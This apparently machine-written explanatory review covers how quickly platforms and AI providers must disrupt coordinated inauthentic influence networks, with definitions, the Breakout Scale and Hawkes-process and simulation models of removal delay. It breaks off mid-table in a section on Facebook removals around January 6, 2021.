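# How early coordinated inauthentic networks must be disrupted to limit their influence

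## What these networks are and how their influence is measured

An influence operation is an organized attempt to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. Governments, state media, political parties and marketing firms for hire all run them. Online operations usually use a network of social media accounts, pages and websites that look unrelated but belong to one operator. Many operators now use AI models to write posts, invent their supposed authors and do office work.

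Platforms such as X, Facebook and TikTok can stop a network by removing its accounts, and AI providers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can stop one by cutting off the operator's access to their models. Both want to act early, but a network can run for months before any real person reads its posts, or do its damage within hours. So "early" needs a reference point, and the choice depends on what influence is and how it is measured.

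### Why platforms judge conduct

The AI providers define influence operations in similar terms. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) counts attempts to shift opinion or politics by people who conceal their identity or aims. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) uses a somewhat wider definition, which includes attempts to distort a single person's beliefs or behavior and treats concealment as typical but not required.

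Platforms more often use the term "coordinated inauthentic behavior." Facebook introduced it in July 2018, while acting against the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organization that had used the site to influence the 2016 US presidential election. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2026) traces how the definition has changed. It first covered pages or people who work together to mislead others about their identity or activity. In October 2019 Facebook added that fake accounts must be central to the operation. The current definition, in Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior*, requires that false identities be central and that operators use adversarial methods to evade detection or look authentic. For a time Meta also required that the network mainly seek to manipulate public debate. It has since dropped that condition, so a network with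 a purely commercial aim can now qualify.

Other platforms use different definitions. Twitter's 2018 definition of an information operation required a reliable link to a government. TikTok's 2023 definition requires an attempt to influence public discussion. Google reports on "coordinated influence operations" without defining them. Mannocci and colleagues attribute these differences to companies reacting to immediate problems, and Grégoire (2021) had already criticized the lack of a consistent definition across platforms in *The Impact Assessment*. Takedown records from two platforms may therefore cover different kinds of activity, which makes it harder to compare how fast the companies act.

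These definitions depend on whether a network deceives people about who is speaking, not on whether its posts are true. Gleicher, then Facebook's head of cybersecurity policy, explained in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (2019) that most of what manipulation campaigns share is not provably false, and that Facebook would accept it as ordinary political speech from a genuine user. Content can also mislead investigators because, as Facebook observed in Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior*, operators reuse real people's posts to build an audience, and real people unwittingly share memes that operators made. Coordination alone is not enough to identify these networks, since political campaigns routinely ask supporters to post together.

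Judging conduct protects ordinary speech but slows enforcement. A moderator can judge a threatening post as soon as it appears, but deceptive conduct shows only across many accounts and actions, so a platform has to wait for some of it to happen.

### Four steps, and who can see each

In *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations*, Nimmo and Hutchins (2023) proposed dividing operations into phases so that investigators could disrupt them sooner and compare findings more easily. Four broad steps are enough to show which parts of an operation each company can see. The steps overlap because accounts post while still gathering followers.

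An operator first needs accounts that pass for people. AI models can supply names, biographies and faces in bulk. One operator in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) posed as Chinese immigrants living in the United States, including students, mothers and clerks. The models also write the software that runs the accounts. Anthropic banned a firm that had used its model Claude to manage about a thousand fake X accounts. Each account went through a "warm-up" period, behaving like an ordinary user before it did any political work. Warm-up is meant to hide the operation from the platform, which sees the sign-ups, the logins and the internet addresses behind them. It doesn't hide the requests for personas or code from the AI provider.

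Next the accounts need real people to follow or engage with them, and the number they attract varies enormously. Grégoire cites a count by the campaign group Avaaz, made before the 2019 European elections, in which the pages that Facebook removed had 5.9 million followers, while the main pages of five far-right parties had 2 million in total. He also cites a Stanford study of 8,558 Twitter accounts that promoted Serbia's president. The median account drew four reactions in total, and 3,244 accounts drew none. AI helps most with making accounts look as if they have an audience. Some of the operators that OpenAI banned in 2024 had its models write replies to their own posts, but none of them attracted much genuine engagement. Outsiders can count followers on public pages, as Avaaz did, but the platform holds the sign-up and login records that help to tell real followers from fake ones.

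AI changes the third step, posting, the most. Operators produce more text, in more languages and with fewer mistakes. Anthropic found one network rewriting the same news story in opposite political directions for different readers. But more text has not reliably brought more readers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a batch of AI-written posts in which some drew tens of thousands of views and others almost none. The company's investigators thought the popularity of the posting account was the likelier explanation for the difference.

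Operators plan campaigns, pick targets and draft material with AI models before posting anything online, so a provider such as Anthropic can sometimes detect an operation while it is still being prepared. Providers may also see an operation's internal records. OpenAI found that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". But providers can't see work done without their models. In the same case, OpenAI's model had refused to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the later status reports suggested that the campaign went ahead without it. These operators also ran AI models on their own machines, where no provider can monitor their use. A social media platform sees every post, link and timestamp, but only on its own service.

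In the last step, outsiders pick up the material, whether a newspaper, a politician or a community that adopts it as its own. AI helps operators build sources that outsiders trust. Anthropic describes fake news sites with invented reporters, and claims that operators passed through a chain of outlets until they looked independently confirmed. Russian operators went further and set up a front called the Social Research Center, whose Latin American researchers apparently did not know who employed them, as Antoniuk reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). A platform can see a candidate repost something, but not what happens in an editorial meeting or a ministry. An AI provider can no longer see the material by this stage, so Anthropic relies on outside researchers, other companies' data and press reports to learn what became of it.

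### The Breakout Scale

The usual measure of how far an operation got is the six-category scale Nimmo proposed in *The Breakout Scale* (Brookings Institution, 2020). Investigators rarely know what an operator was trying to achieve, so Nimmo based the categories on things anyone can observe from the moment a post goes up.

| Category | How far the operation has traveled |
|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform |
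| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
| Three | Several communities on several social media platforms |
| Four | Out of social media and into mainstream news coverage |
| Five | Amplification by high-profile people, such as celebrities or political candidates |
| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence |

In the lower three categories, analysts count the places where the material has appeared. From Category Four upward, they look at who has repeated it and what followed. An operation does not have to move through the categories in order. If a candidate reposts a claim from an obscure account, the operation reaches Category Five the same day, which is a problem for any plan to intervene at Category Two or Three.

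Category Two also covers both networks whose accounts engage only with each other and networks with a modest real following, which call for different degrees of urgency. OpenAI rated none of the five operations it assessed in 2024 above Category Two, and explained the rating as activity on several platforms with no breakout into authentic communities. Anthropic interprets the category the same way. But under Nimmo's wording, an operation that had reached several real communities on Facebook alone would also be a Two.

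Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* (2020) presents it as an advantage that analysts can rate impact without measuring any change in the behavior of the people targeted. A rating therefore shows where content traveled, but not whether anyone thought or acted differently. EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact* calls the first kind of evidence "potential impact" and the second "effective impact", and notes that the second usually takes research on human subjects. *Maps Without Destinations* (2026), from SKEMA Publika, the think tank of a French business school, defines influence more strictly, as a change in behavior compared with what would probably have happened otherwise. It treats views, shares and network maps as useful only as steps toward estimating that change.

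*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* raises a different objection, that the scale suits campaigns seeking virality but fits poorly when AI personas build relationships or settle into a community. A persona that spent months in one private group and changed forty votes there would be in Category One, while a hashtag that thousands of people in several communities scrolled past could reach Category Three.

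Analysts still use the Breakout Scale, with some reason. EU DisinfoLab compared six frameworks and found that only two, the Breakout Scale and its own index for single hoaxes, had indicators and thresholds clear enough to apply. The ratings allow a rough comparison between operations, but they are much weaker evidence that a takedown worked. Anthropic reports that most of the content it found drew little or no authentic engagement, and that in several cases it stopped the operation before an audience could form. A low rating on the day of the ban is equally consistent with an operation that the ban cut short and one that would have failed anyway. Telling them apart requires the kind of counterfactual that SKEMA Publika asks for, in this case an estimate of what would have happened without the takedown.

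### Three time scales

A post gathers its views and reshares over minutes to days. To limit its spread, a platform has to act within that time, and an AI provider has to act before the post exists.

An account builds its audience over weeks to years, and every later post benefits from it. A takedown that comes far too late to limit any one post's reach can still be early in the growth of that audience, if it removes the accounts before they have many real followers. Operators may keep some of their audience after the removal. Grégoire points out that operators who lose a page or group sometimes direct their followers to a new one, which a network made up entirely of fake accounts would have no reason to do.

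The operator can last for years because removing accounts leaves its staff, money and client in place. From the Chinese status reports, OpenAI inferred an effort with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts across scores of platforms. In 2019, Gleicher announced rules under which Facebook would permanently ban any organization that existed mainly to run manipulation campaigns, not only the accounts it had used, but such a ban covers only the company's own services.

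### Three kinds of delay

Accounts of how quickly companies respond often confuse different intervals. Removal delay is the time from a post's publication to its removal. Detection latency is the time from a network's first activity to its identification by an AI provider or platform. The company then investigates, issues a ban, and finally makes a public announcement. In the cases OpenAI described in 2024, investigations took days with AI tools, where they would once have taken weeks or months.

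Outsiders often know only when a network's removal was announced, not when it happened. In *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), published on August 25, 2026, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently banned" a group of accounts, but gave no day or month. Anthropic published a report in September 2026 on activity it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, so a ban may have come as much as nine months before the report. Sometimes the delay is a matter of policy. Under the 2019 rules that Gleicher set out, Facebook would announce foreign and government operations, and anything tied to a civic event, at the time of enforcement, but hold most domestic cases for a regular report. The public record is also selective, since Meta does not try to cover every removal and Anthropic chooses its most notable cases.

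The time between a network's start and the public announcement of its discovery is therefore an upper limit on how long detection took, provided that investigators found the network's true beginning. An AI provider might also catch an operator within days of its first prompt when the network is already years old. All the operations in OpenAI's 2024 report mixed AI output with older material, and some, such as the Chinese network Spamouflage, were already well known.

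Removal delay also needs careful measurement, because a single takedown removes posts of different ages. Suppose a network posts at a steady rate for 90 days and the platform removes everything on the last day. The newest post has been up for minutes, the oldest for 90 days, and the average for 45. If a typical post collects nearly all its views on its first day, the takedown interrupts the spread of roughly one post in ninety. Nearly all of its benefit then comes from cutting the accounts off from their followers and preventing later posts.

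## Mathematical models of how removal delay changes spread

The 90-day network example assumed that a typical post collects nearly all its views on the first day. Some posts draw replies and reshares for much longer, and each of those can prompt others. The benefit of a late removal therefore depends on how slowly interest in a post fades and how many further posts it prompts. Researchers study this with models because a proper experiment would need a platform to apply different removal rules to millions of people, which outsiders can't arrange.

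### Posts that trigger other posts

The easiest model to work through by hand is in *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content* (Schneider and Rizoiu, 2023), which examines whether European rules that make platforms remove harmful posts within a set time could be effective on a site as fast as Twitter. It uses a Hawkes, or self-exciting, process, in which each event temporarily makes further events more likely. Here the events are posts on a topic. A few arrive unprompted, at the background rate, and earlier posts trigger the rest. The posts that one post triggers directly are its offspring.

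A post of age t triggers further posts at a rate proportional to 1/(t + c)^(1 + θ). The constant c is a short wait before anyone reacts, which Schneider and Rizoiu set at 30 seconds, and θ controls how fast people forget the post. Posts from accounts with more followers have a higher rate at every age. The rate drops steeply in the first minutes and then declines slowly, so a day-old post can still trigger others.

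Adding up this rate over all time and averaging over accounts of different sizes gives n∗, the expected number of direct offspring per post. It works like the reproduction number of a disease. If n∗ is below 1, every discussion eventually dies out, and a post and all its descendants number, on average, 1 + n∗ + n∗² + … = 1/(1 − n∗).

The half-life is the time by which a post has produced half its direct offspring:

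half-life = c × (2^(1/θ) − 1)

If the platform removes the post at time D, it triggers nothing more. Write n∗(D) for the direct offspring it has produced by then:

n∗(D) = n∗ × (1 − (c / (c + D))^θ)

The harm reduction is the share of the family that removal prevents. It compares a family of 1/(1 − n∗(D)) posts with one of 1/(1 − n∗), and simplifies to:

harm reduction = (n∗ − n∗(D)) / (1 − n∗(D))

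"Harm" here is a count of posts. The model has no measure of who read them or what they did afterwards.

### A worked example

Schneider and Rizoiu fitted the model to tweets from the second half of 2022, about 479,000 with the hashtag #climatescam and 279,000 with #americafirst or a variant of it. The typical #climatescam discussion had an n∗ of 0.75 and a half-life of 7.48 minutes, and the typical #americafirst discussion had an n∗ of 0.44 and a half-life of 13.97 minutes. Putting these half-lives and c = 30 seconds into the first formula gives a θ of about 0.25 for #climatescam and 0.21 for #americafirst.

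For #climatescam with removal after 24 hours, c/(c + D) is 30/86,430. Raising that to the power 0.25 gives about 0.14, so the post has already produced 0.65 of its expected 0.75 direct offspring, and 14% are still to come. Removal cuts the family by 29%, from 1/0.25, or 4 posts, to 1/0.35, or about 2.84.

| Hashtag | Removal after | Direct offspring already posted | Harm reduction | Harm reduction if only the original post goes |
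|---|---|---|---|---|
| #climatescam | 10 minutes | 53% | 58% | 35% |
| #climatescam | 1 hour | 70% | 47% | 23% |
| #climatescam | 24 hours | 86% | 29% | 10% |
| #americafirst | 10 minutes | 47% | 30% | 24% |
| #americafirst | 1 hour | 63% | 23% | 16% |
| #americafirst | 24 hours | 81% | 13% | 9% |

Removal at 24 hours still reduces the spread of #climatescam surprisingly well, even though the hashtag's half-life is under eight minutes. This is partly because of the long tail, and partly because each prevented offspring would have had offspring of its own. At an n∗ of 0.75, preventing one offspring prevents an average of four posts, including itself.

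The harm reduction for #americafirst is low even when posts are removed after ten minutes, and faster removal could not improve it much. If a post is removed the moment it goes up, D and n∗(D) are both zero, and the harm reduction equals n∗. The maximum reduction is therefore 75% for #climatescam and 44% for #americafirst. It falls short of 100% because the family includes the original post, which removal can't prevent. A typical #americafirst post has a family of only 1.8, so the original makes up more than half of it. Highly viral posts have large families in which the original hardly counts, so removal can reduce their harm by the largest share.

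Part of the gap between the hashtags therefore comes from counting the original post in the total harm. Dividing the harm reduction by n∗ leaves out the original and gives the share of its descendants that removal prevents. At 24 hours, that share is 39% for #climatescam and 30% for #americafirst. Removal still prevents a larger share when content is more viral, but the difference is smaller than the harm reduction figures suggest.

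The formula also gives the deadline for preventing a chosen share of the harm. To prevent 20% of it, a platform would have to remove a typical #americafirst post within 2.22 hours. For #climatescam, the formula gives a deadline of about a week. Schneider and Rizoiu conclude that human flaggers should focus on posts with an n∗ above 0.8, whatever the topic, because very viral posts appeared under both hashtags. Following that advice requires estimating n∗ while a post is still new.

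These percentages are rough. The half-lives and n∗ values are medians, and the discussions vary a lot. For #climatescam, the reduction from removal at 24 hours ranges from 15% to 50%. The model also assumes that harmful posts spread like harmless ones on the same topic, because nobody had sorted the tweets into harmful and harmless.

The largest assumption, made by using n∗(D) for every generation, is that the platform also finds each harmful descendant and removes it at the same age D. If the platform removes only the original, each descendant can still produce its full number of offspring, and the harm reduction shrinks to n∗ − n∗(D), shown in the last column of the table. For #climatescam, with removal at 24 hours, that reduction is 10%, about a third of the published figure. For an influence operation, the right figure depends on who wrote the offspring. A takedown removes replies and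 reshares from the network's own accounts, but not the posts that real people wrote in response.

In the formula, D starts at publication, but a legal deadline starts when someone reports the post. A platform that meets a 24-hour deadline therefore achieves the 29% only if someone reports the post as soon as it goes up.

### How long platforms leave illegal posts up

Most of the delay in removing a post comes before anyone reports it. In *Delayed takedown of illegal content on social media makes moderation ineffective* (2025, revised 2026), Truong, Kim and colleagues measured the delay using the transparency database that the EU set up under its Digital Services Act. Platforms must file a statement there for each moderation decision, giving the dates of the post and the decision. The researchers took every 2024 statement in which one of five platforms gave illegality as the reason, and fitted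 a curve to how long each post had stayed up.

| Platform | Statements | Median delay | Mean delay | Median delay when the fit follows the slowest removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 93,358 | 4 days | about 6 days | 1,221 days |
| Facebook | 8,613 | 21 days | about 30 days | 390 days |
| Instagram | 3,005 | 60 days | about 87 days | 340 days |
| Snapchat | 2,142 | 94 days | about 136 days | 360 days |
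| YouTube | 408,400 | 198 days | about 286 days | 786 days |

The last column shows how loosely the curve fits. The curve assumes that a post has the same chance of removal every day, and it describes the quick removals reasonably well. But a post that survives the first weeks has fewer viewers, so fewer people report it and its chance of removal falls. TikTok appears to be the fastest platform on one fit and the slowest on the other. The fitted delay also depends on the type of content, ranging on YouTube from 12 days for one category of illegal content to 2,362 days for another.

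These delays are longer than the ones platforms report. In their 2024 transparency reports, most platforms gave a median of under 24 hours from notification to action. Both can be true because the reports measure from notification and the database measures from publication. Truong and colleagues conclude that deadlines can do little to shorten the interval from publication to action. They also note that, contrary to a common impression, the Digital Services Act sets no number of hours and only calls on platforms to act "expeditiously". The 24-hour rule for obviously illegal posts came from older German and Austrian laws that the Act has replaced.

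The audit is indirect evidence about influence operations. Platforms usually remove networks for breaking their own rules on deception, but the researchers counted only statements that cited illegality. They also excluded X because its data looked suspicious. Posts that platforms never find leave no statements, so the true delays are longer than any of the fits estimate.

### Simulating the delay

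Truong and colleagues simulated a social network to study how such delays affect the spread of illegal posts. Their agent-based model, SimSoM, gives each simulated user simple rules and tracks the overall pattern that results. It has 10,006 users, connected in the same way as a sample of real Twitter accounts, with about 180 followers each. At every step, a user either writes a new post or reshares one from their feed, favoring posts that are appealing, recent and already popular. One user in ten is "high-risk" and often posts illegal material, and one post in a hundred overall is illegal. The model removes illegal posts at random, at a rate that gives the chosen average delay, and deletes every copy of a removed post from every feed.

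The researchers ran the simulation 70 times without removal and 70 times for each delay, and compared three outcomes. Prevalence is the share of illegal material in people's feeds once the simulation has settled. Impressions are the number of times users see this material, and reach is the number of users who see it at least once.

With an average delay under nine hours, prevalence, impressions and reach all fell by 95 to 100%. At an average of one day, impressions and reach fell by only about 60%. The reduction in prevalence shrank more slowly, from 95% at nine hours to almost none at 46 days. Delay weakens the effect on exposure sooner because people see a post mostly while it is new, so removing it some days later can clear it from feeds after many people have already seen it.

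The paper is slightly inconsistent about how long a delay can be before removal stops helping. Its introduction gives "a couple of weeks", but its results and discussion give 46 days. The difference doesn't matter for YouTube, Snapchat and Instagram, whose average delays exceed both limits, or for TikTok, whose six-day average is within both. Facebook's 30-day average lies between them. If the shorter limit is right, Facebook's removals of illegal posts would have had almost no effect on how many people saw them.

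The results held up when the researchers changed the number of high-risk users, the share of illegal posts and the shape of the network. The assumption that illegal posts are exactly as appealing as legal ones probably matters more. The researchers acknowledge that delay does more harm than the simulation shows if operators write posts that people are especially likely to share.

SimSoM's 60% reduction at one day and the Hawkes model's 29% measure different things. In SimSoM, one day is the average delay, so the program removes about a third of the posts within nine hours, while a few survive for several days. SimSoM also deletes every copy of a post at once, whereas the Hawkes model removes each descendant only when it reaches the age at which its parent was removed. The Hawkes model also counts the original post as part of the harm. Neither figure is wrong, but anyone who quotes one should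 say what was removed.

### Stopping a topic and banning accounts

In *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues (2022) modeled how false stories from the 2020 US election spread on Twitter. They fitted their model to 454 bursts of activity, totaling 10.5 million posts, in five-minute steps. In the model, each burst has a hidden quantity called virality. Each new post raises virality by an amount that depends on its author's follower count, and virality decays as people lose interest. Its current level predicts the number of posts in the next five minutes.

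To simulate removal, Bak-Coleman and colleagues stopped all posting about a story at a chosen time. Stopping it after 30 minutes cut the total number of posts by 93.8%, and after four hours by 55.6%. For comparison, Schneider and Rizoiu's formula gives 52% and 39% for #climatescam at those delays. Most of the difference comes from the assumed intervention, since silencing a whole topic at once is much more drastic than removing posts one at a time. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call their own assumption generous. If the platform acts on only a fifth of the stories, most of the benefit disappears.

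A much gentler measure was nearly as effective in the model. A "circuit breaker" that lowers a story's virality by 10% after four hours, for example by withdrawing algorithmic promotion, cut posts by 45.3%. Platforms could use it before they finish investigating, which matters for coordinated networks because investigating them is slow.

The same study is one of the few to also test bans. Removing 1,504 accounts that had disappeared from Twitter by late January 2021 reduced engagement by 30%, according to the paper, although the interval printed next to that figure, 10.2% to 22.7%, doesn't contain it. Banning verified accounts after their third false story reduced engagement by 12.7%. Extending that rule to unverified accounts had a large effect only when it covered everyone with more than about 10,000 followers, which meant banning a great many people. A package of mild measures did better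 than most of them alone, cutting engagement by 53.3%. It combined circuit breakers on 5% of stories after two hours, removal of some of those stories after four, small prompts to users and a limited ban rule. Bans don't require a fast reaction to each story, because the accounts are already gone when it breaks, but the platform must have identified those accounts from earlier behavior.

*Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas* (Lou, Flammini and Menczer, 2019), from a group at Indiana University, examines how many real followers fake accounts need before they do serious damage, a question that does not involve time. It simulates a network of people and bots using an early form of what became SimSoM. The simulated people prefer to reshare good posts but can look at only a few at a time, while the bots publish worthless posts that look attractive. A setting called infiltration ranges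 from zero, where nobody follows a bot, to one, where everyone follows all of them.

Average quality and the network's ability to favor good posts over bad ones both dropped abruptly once infiltration reached about 1%. Above that level, the attractiveness of the bots' posts made little difference. Targeting popular accounts at that level also did less harm than picking followers at random, because the worthless posts piled up in a few well-connected feeds. The later version of the work, *Quantifying the Vulnerabilities of the Online Public Square to Adversarial Manipulation Tactics* (Truong, Lou and colleagues), ran the simulation on a network taken from real data.

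If the 1% threshold is real, a platform's deadline depends on the size of a network's audience rather than the age of its accounts. A takedown at 5% would be late even if the accounts were only a month old. But Lou and colleagues measured each level of infiltration after the simulation had settled and never removed the bots, so it is a guess that the quality of feeds would recover after a takedown. The 1% figure also comes from simulations of ten thousand people or fewer.

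### Removing whole networks

Recent work has moved from posts to groups of accounts. It often borrows from network dismantling, which *If It Looks Like a User* (Verdolotti et al., 2026) describes as removing nodes step by step to disrupt a network as much as possible. Most of these studies focus on which accounts to remove and how much difference those accounts made, and much less on when to remove them.

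A takedown can prevent at most the spread that the network itself would have contributed. Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this contribution after the fact in *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*. They took 49,331 retweet cascades from the 2019 British election, each a chain of reshares starting from one tweet. In each cascade, they counted the ordinary users whom coordinated accounts had reached directly, and compared this with the most users that the same number of accounts could have reached from the best positions. The coordinated accounts had little influence. Some of them may have been ordinary activists, because the data show which accounts acted together but not which were fake.

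The researchers also built retweet networks for 19 state-backed campaigns that Twitter itself had identified. They simulated how far a message would travel if it started from the operation's accounts, from the same number of well-connected accounts, or from accounts picked at random. In several campaigns, the operation's accounts spread the message at least as far as the well-connected ones. An early takedown could have reduced the spread of these campaigns, whereas even a perfect one would have changed little for the British cascades. However, the simulation favors the operations because it starts with all their accounts active and includes those accounts in the total reached. In the Spanish campaign, 140 of the 275 accounts in the network belonged to the operation.

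Platforms rarely catch a whole network, so it matters which accounts they remove. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) looked at 11 coordinated groups active at the start of the 2023 war. Among the posts that these groups had pushed hardest, 12 were misleading, and 178 coordinated accounts had retweeted them 237 times. Removing the nine accounts that retweeted these posts most would have eliminated 18.6% of the retweets, and removing the top 30 would have eliminated 37.1%. The rest came mostly from 147 accounts that had each retweeted a misleading post once. A platform that didn't yet know which posts were misleading, and so removed the most active accounts overall, would have cut far fewer of those retweets, and the groups would still have retweeted every misleading post at least once.

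This analysis subtracts only the removed accounts' own retweets. It leaves out people who saw a post because of those retweets and passed it on, so it probably understates the effect of early removal. It also assumes that everyone else would have behaved the same way. *Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this assumption. It used language models to simulate users. Before a hateful post began to spread, it removed the 10% of users who engaged most with toxic posts. In dense networks, the hateful cascades shrank by only 7.5 to 12.9%, and harmless discussion fell by 5.7%. In a sparse network, the cascade grew. So even removal with no delay can achieve little when it targets the most active users and misses the source.

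Simulations of complete campaigns may eventually show how early a network must be removed. In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) simulate AI-run operations among as many as 100,000 agents, with each campaign passing through ten phases, from reconnaissance to evaluation. They measure success by how much further simulated opinion moves toward the operator's goal than in a matched run without operators, which is in effect a takedown before the first post. Stopping the operators at the end of each phase in turn would show platforms how a campaign's influence changes with removal delay, though only for simulated opinions, which the researchers don't present as estimates of real persuasion.

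### From one post to a campaign

The Hawkes model can give a rough estimate of how the date of a network's removal affects its spread. An operator's own posts belong to the background rate, so a takedown lowers that rate and also prevents any further posts that existing ones would have triggered.

Suppose an operator plans to post at a steady rate for 180 days, and the posts behave like typical #climatescam tweets. On day 90, the platform removes all the operator's accounts but leaves other people's posts alone. At that point, the network's existing posts still have about 6% of their direct offspring to come, on average. The long tail makes this share larger than the one post in ninety that the earlier example allowed. The estimate depends on the tail keeping its shape for three months, while Schneider and Rizoiu examined only 24 hours. Cutting off these remaining offspring adds only about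 two percentage points to the spread that the takedown prevents. The other 50 points come from the 90 days of posts that never appear.

By the same calculation, a takedown on day 10 prevents about 95% of the campaign's total, and one on day 150 prevents about 20%. The decline is nearly linear, with each week of delay reducing the prevented share of a 180-day campaign by about 4 percentage points. The half-life of a post, which matters a great deal when a platform removes single posts, hardly matters here. If a network is built to operate only in the last three days before an election, a takedown delayed by a week prevents none of its activity.

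The straight line assumes that every post reaches the same number of people. None of the models above lets accounts gain followers, though real networks try hard to do so. If each post's reach grew in proportion to the network's age, the first half of the campaign would account for only a quarter of the total reach, and a takedown on day 90 would prevent about three-quarters of it.

Replacement has the opposite effect. The calculation assumes the operator stops for good on the day of the removal, but one who returns to the old rate two weeks later, with an equally large audience, loses only about 8% of the campaign. Operators do come back, and how quickly they recover their audience determines which of these figures is more accurate.

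Removing a network does not necessarily return people to how they were before. In the Hawkes model, the only benefit of removal is the posts it prevents, and people who had already joined in are assumed to be unchanged. *Conspiracy Theory Rabbit Holes Emerge via Interacting Contagions* (2026) fitted a model to human retweets and replies in which adopting one conspiracy theory changes how susceptible a person is to others. Reducing the visibility of conspiracy posts by 95% cut the simulated spread by about 82%. Prompts that led people to reject half of the theories before endorsing them, a much milder intervention, cut it by about 73%. Hiding posts or silencing people after they have adopted a theory comes too late to prevent the change in susceptibility, and so does a takedown for anyone the network has already persuaded.

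## How quickly posts spread and how early a large cascade can be predicted

Speed matters most for posts that will reach many people, and platforms have to find those among far more posts than they can review. *Just Another Hour on TikTok* (2025) estimates that users posted about 269 million videos on TikTok in a single day in April 2024. Platforms therefore have to predict which posts will spread widely, and while they wait for a better prediction, more people see the posts.

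### Half-lives by platform

The most widely quoted half-lives come from *Lifespan (Half-Life) of Social Media Posts* (2026), a list that the consultant Scott Graffius updates every year. They are based on engagement, meaning likes, shares and comments. The 2023 edition gave 24 minutes for Twitter and 105 minutes for Facebook, and Graffius notes on his site that Schneider and Rizoiu cited it in their study of removal deadlines. The 2026 edition gives 52 minutes for X and 86 minutes for Facebook. Graffius describes his data only in general terms, as 5.6 million posts from platforms' own interfaces, commercial datasets, research databases and other places, so it is hard to tell whether the Twitter figure doubled because the platform changed or because the mix of posts did.

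In December 2022, Twitter started showing how many times each tweet had been viewed, which allowed a direct check of Graffius's estimate. In *The Half-Life of a Tweet*, Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023) recorded the view counts of about 5,000 tweets a thousand times over eleven hours, and again after 24 hours. The median tweet took 79.5 minutes to reach half of its 24-hour views, more than three times Graffius's 24 minutes. Because he reports averages, the fairer comparison is with their mean of 131.6 minutes, more than five times his figure.

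Both could be right, because views and engagement may build up at different speeds. But older retweet data also support a figure nearer an hour. *Deciding what to display* (2014) cites a finding that half of all retweets came within the first hour and some came as much as a month later. Schneider and Rizoiu's own fitted half-lives are much shorter, but they count only the tweets that a post triggers directly. Views are the most useful measure for limiting influence, since a post can affect people who never react to it.

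Even 79.5 minutes is a little too short, because Pfeffer and colleagues ignored views after the first day. About a third of the tweets that had any views gained over 10% more between the first day and the third.

They also followed a larger sample of about 22,000 tweets for half an hour each. Views came fastest 72 seconds after posting, and after 20 minutes the typical tweet had about 27% of the views it would have after a day. At the end of the half hour, the median tweet had seven views and 15.6% had none. *Cascades* (2017) found that almost all views come from the author's followers and their followers.

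Videos draw attention for longer than tweets, but how much longer depends heavily on how half-life is defined. *Half-life of Youtube News Videos* (Sargsyan, Dutta and Pfeffer, 2025) tracked the hourly views of 48,406 videos from 624 news channels in 75 countries. The median video reached half of its first-day views after 6 hours, and the mean was 7.3 hours. Graffius gives YouTube a half-life of 10.6 days. Much of the gap probably comes from the definition, because a half-life that counts only the first day can't exceed 24 hours. *Whose Advantage?* (2022) followed videos on controversial topics for 120 days and found that their daily views rarely fell to zero even at the end, while tweets about the same videos largely stopped much sooner. Removing a month-old video can therefore still prevent many views, which is rarely true of a month-old tweet. News videos probably lose viewers fastest,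 since interest in most of them fades within days.

The only half-life for TikTok in these sources is Graffius's figure of "0 minutes", with exceptions for videos that go viral. It may mean that the typical video gets no engagement, but it can't describe the widely viewed videos that matter here. Among the short videos collected for *Short-video Propagation Influence Rating* (2025), likes kept growing until about the tenth day, and almost all videos had peaked within two weeks. The average TikTok video in the 2024 sample had about 2,500 views, though a minority of very popular videos probably raises that average.

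| Platform and posts | Measure | Half-life | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, all kinds of accounts | Engagement | 52 minutes (average) | Graffius |
| Twitter, random tweets | Views in the first 24 hours | 79.5 minutes (median), 131.6 minutes (mean) | Pfeffer and colleagues |
| Facebook | Engagement | 86 minutes (average) | Graffius |
| Reddit | Engagement | 2.5 hours (average) | Graffius |
| Instagram | Engagement | 18.3 hours (average) | Graffius |
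| YouTube, news videos | Views in the first 24 hours | 6 hours (median), 7.3 hours (mean) | Sargsyan and colleagues |
| YouTube, all videos | Engagement | 10.6 days (average) | Graffius |

The speed at which posts spread varies widely within a platform. Country averages for YouTube news ranged from 4 hours in Malta and Taiwan to 15 hours in Saudi Arabia, so the same removal delay would prevent much more viewing in some countries than in others. A model can partly predict this variation. Sargsyan and colleagues trained one to sort videos into fast and slow, and it scored nearly 0.82 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is higher when a model finds more of the right items and raises fewer false alarms. The most useful inputs were the number of videos the channel had posted, the country's average, the channel's age and the video's length. A platform knows all of these when someone uploads the video,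 so it could set different deadlines for different channels.

### How late Facebook removed posts around January 6, 2021

The best field evidence on removal delay comes from the weeks around the January 6, 2021 attack on the US Capitol by supporters of Donald Trump. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (2023) uses another research team's daily records of posts on the Facebook pages of 2,551 US news publishers and commentators. Each day, that team's software listed new posts and updated the counts of likes, shares and comments on older ones. When the researchers checked again in September 2021, 10,811 posts from the period had disappeared. They treated the last day each post appeared in the daily records as its removal date.

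They then estimated how much engagement each removal had prevented, based on how many more reactions surviving posts on the same page usually collected after the age at which the post was removed. When they tested the method on 10,000 surviving posts with invented removal dates, the estimated totals were within 5% of the actual totals.

| Posts removed | Number | Median age when last seen | Engagement prevented |
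|---|---|---|---|
| December 14 to January 3 | 3,843 | 21 hours | 21.2% |
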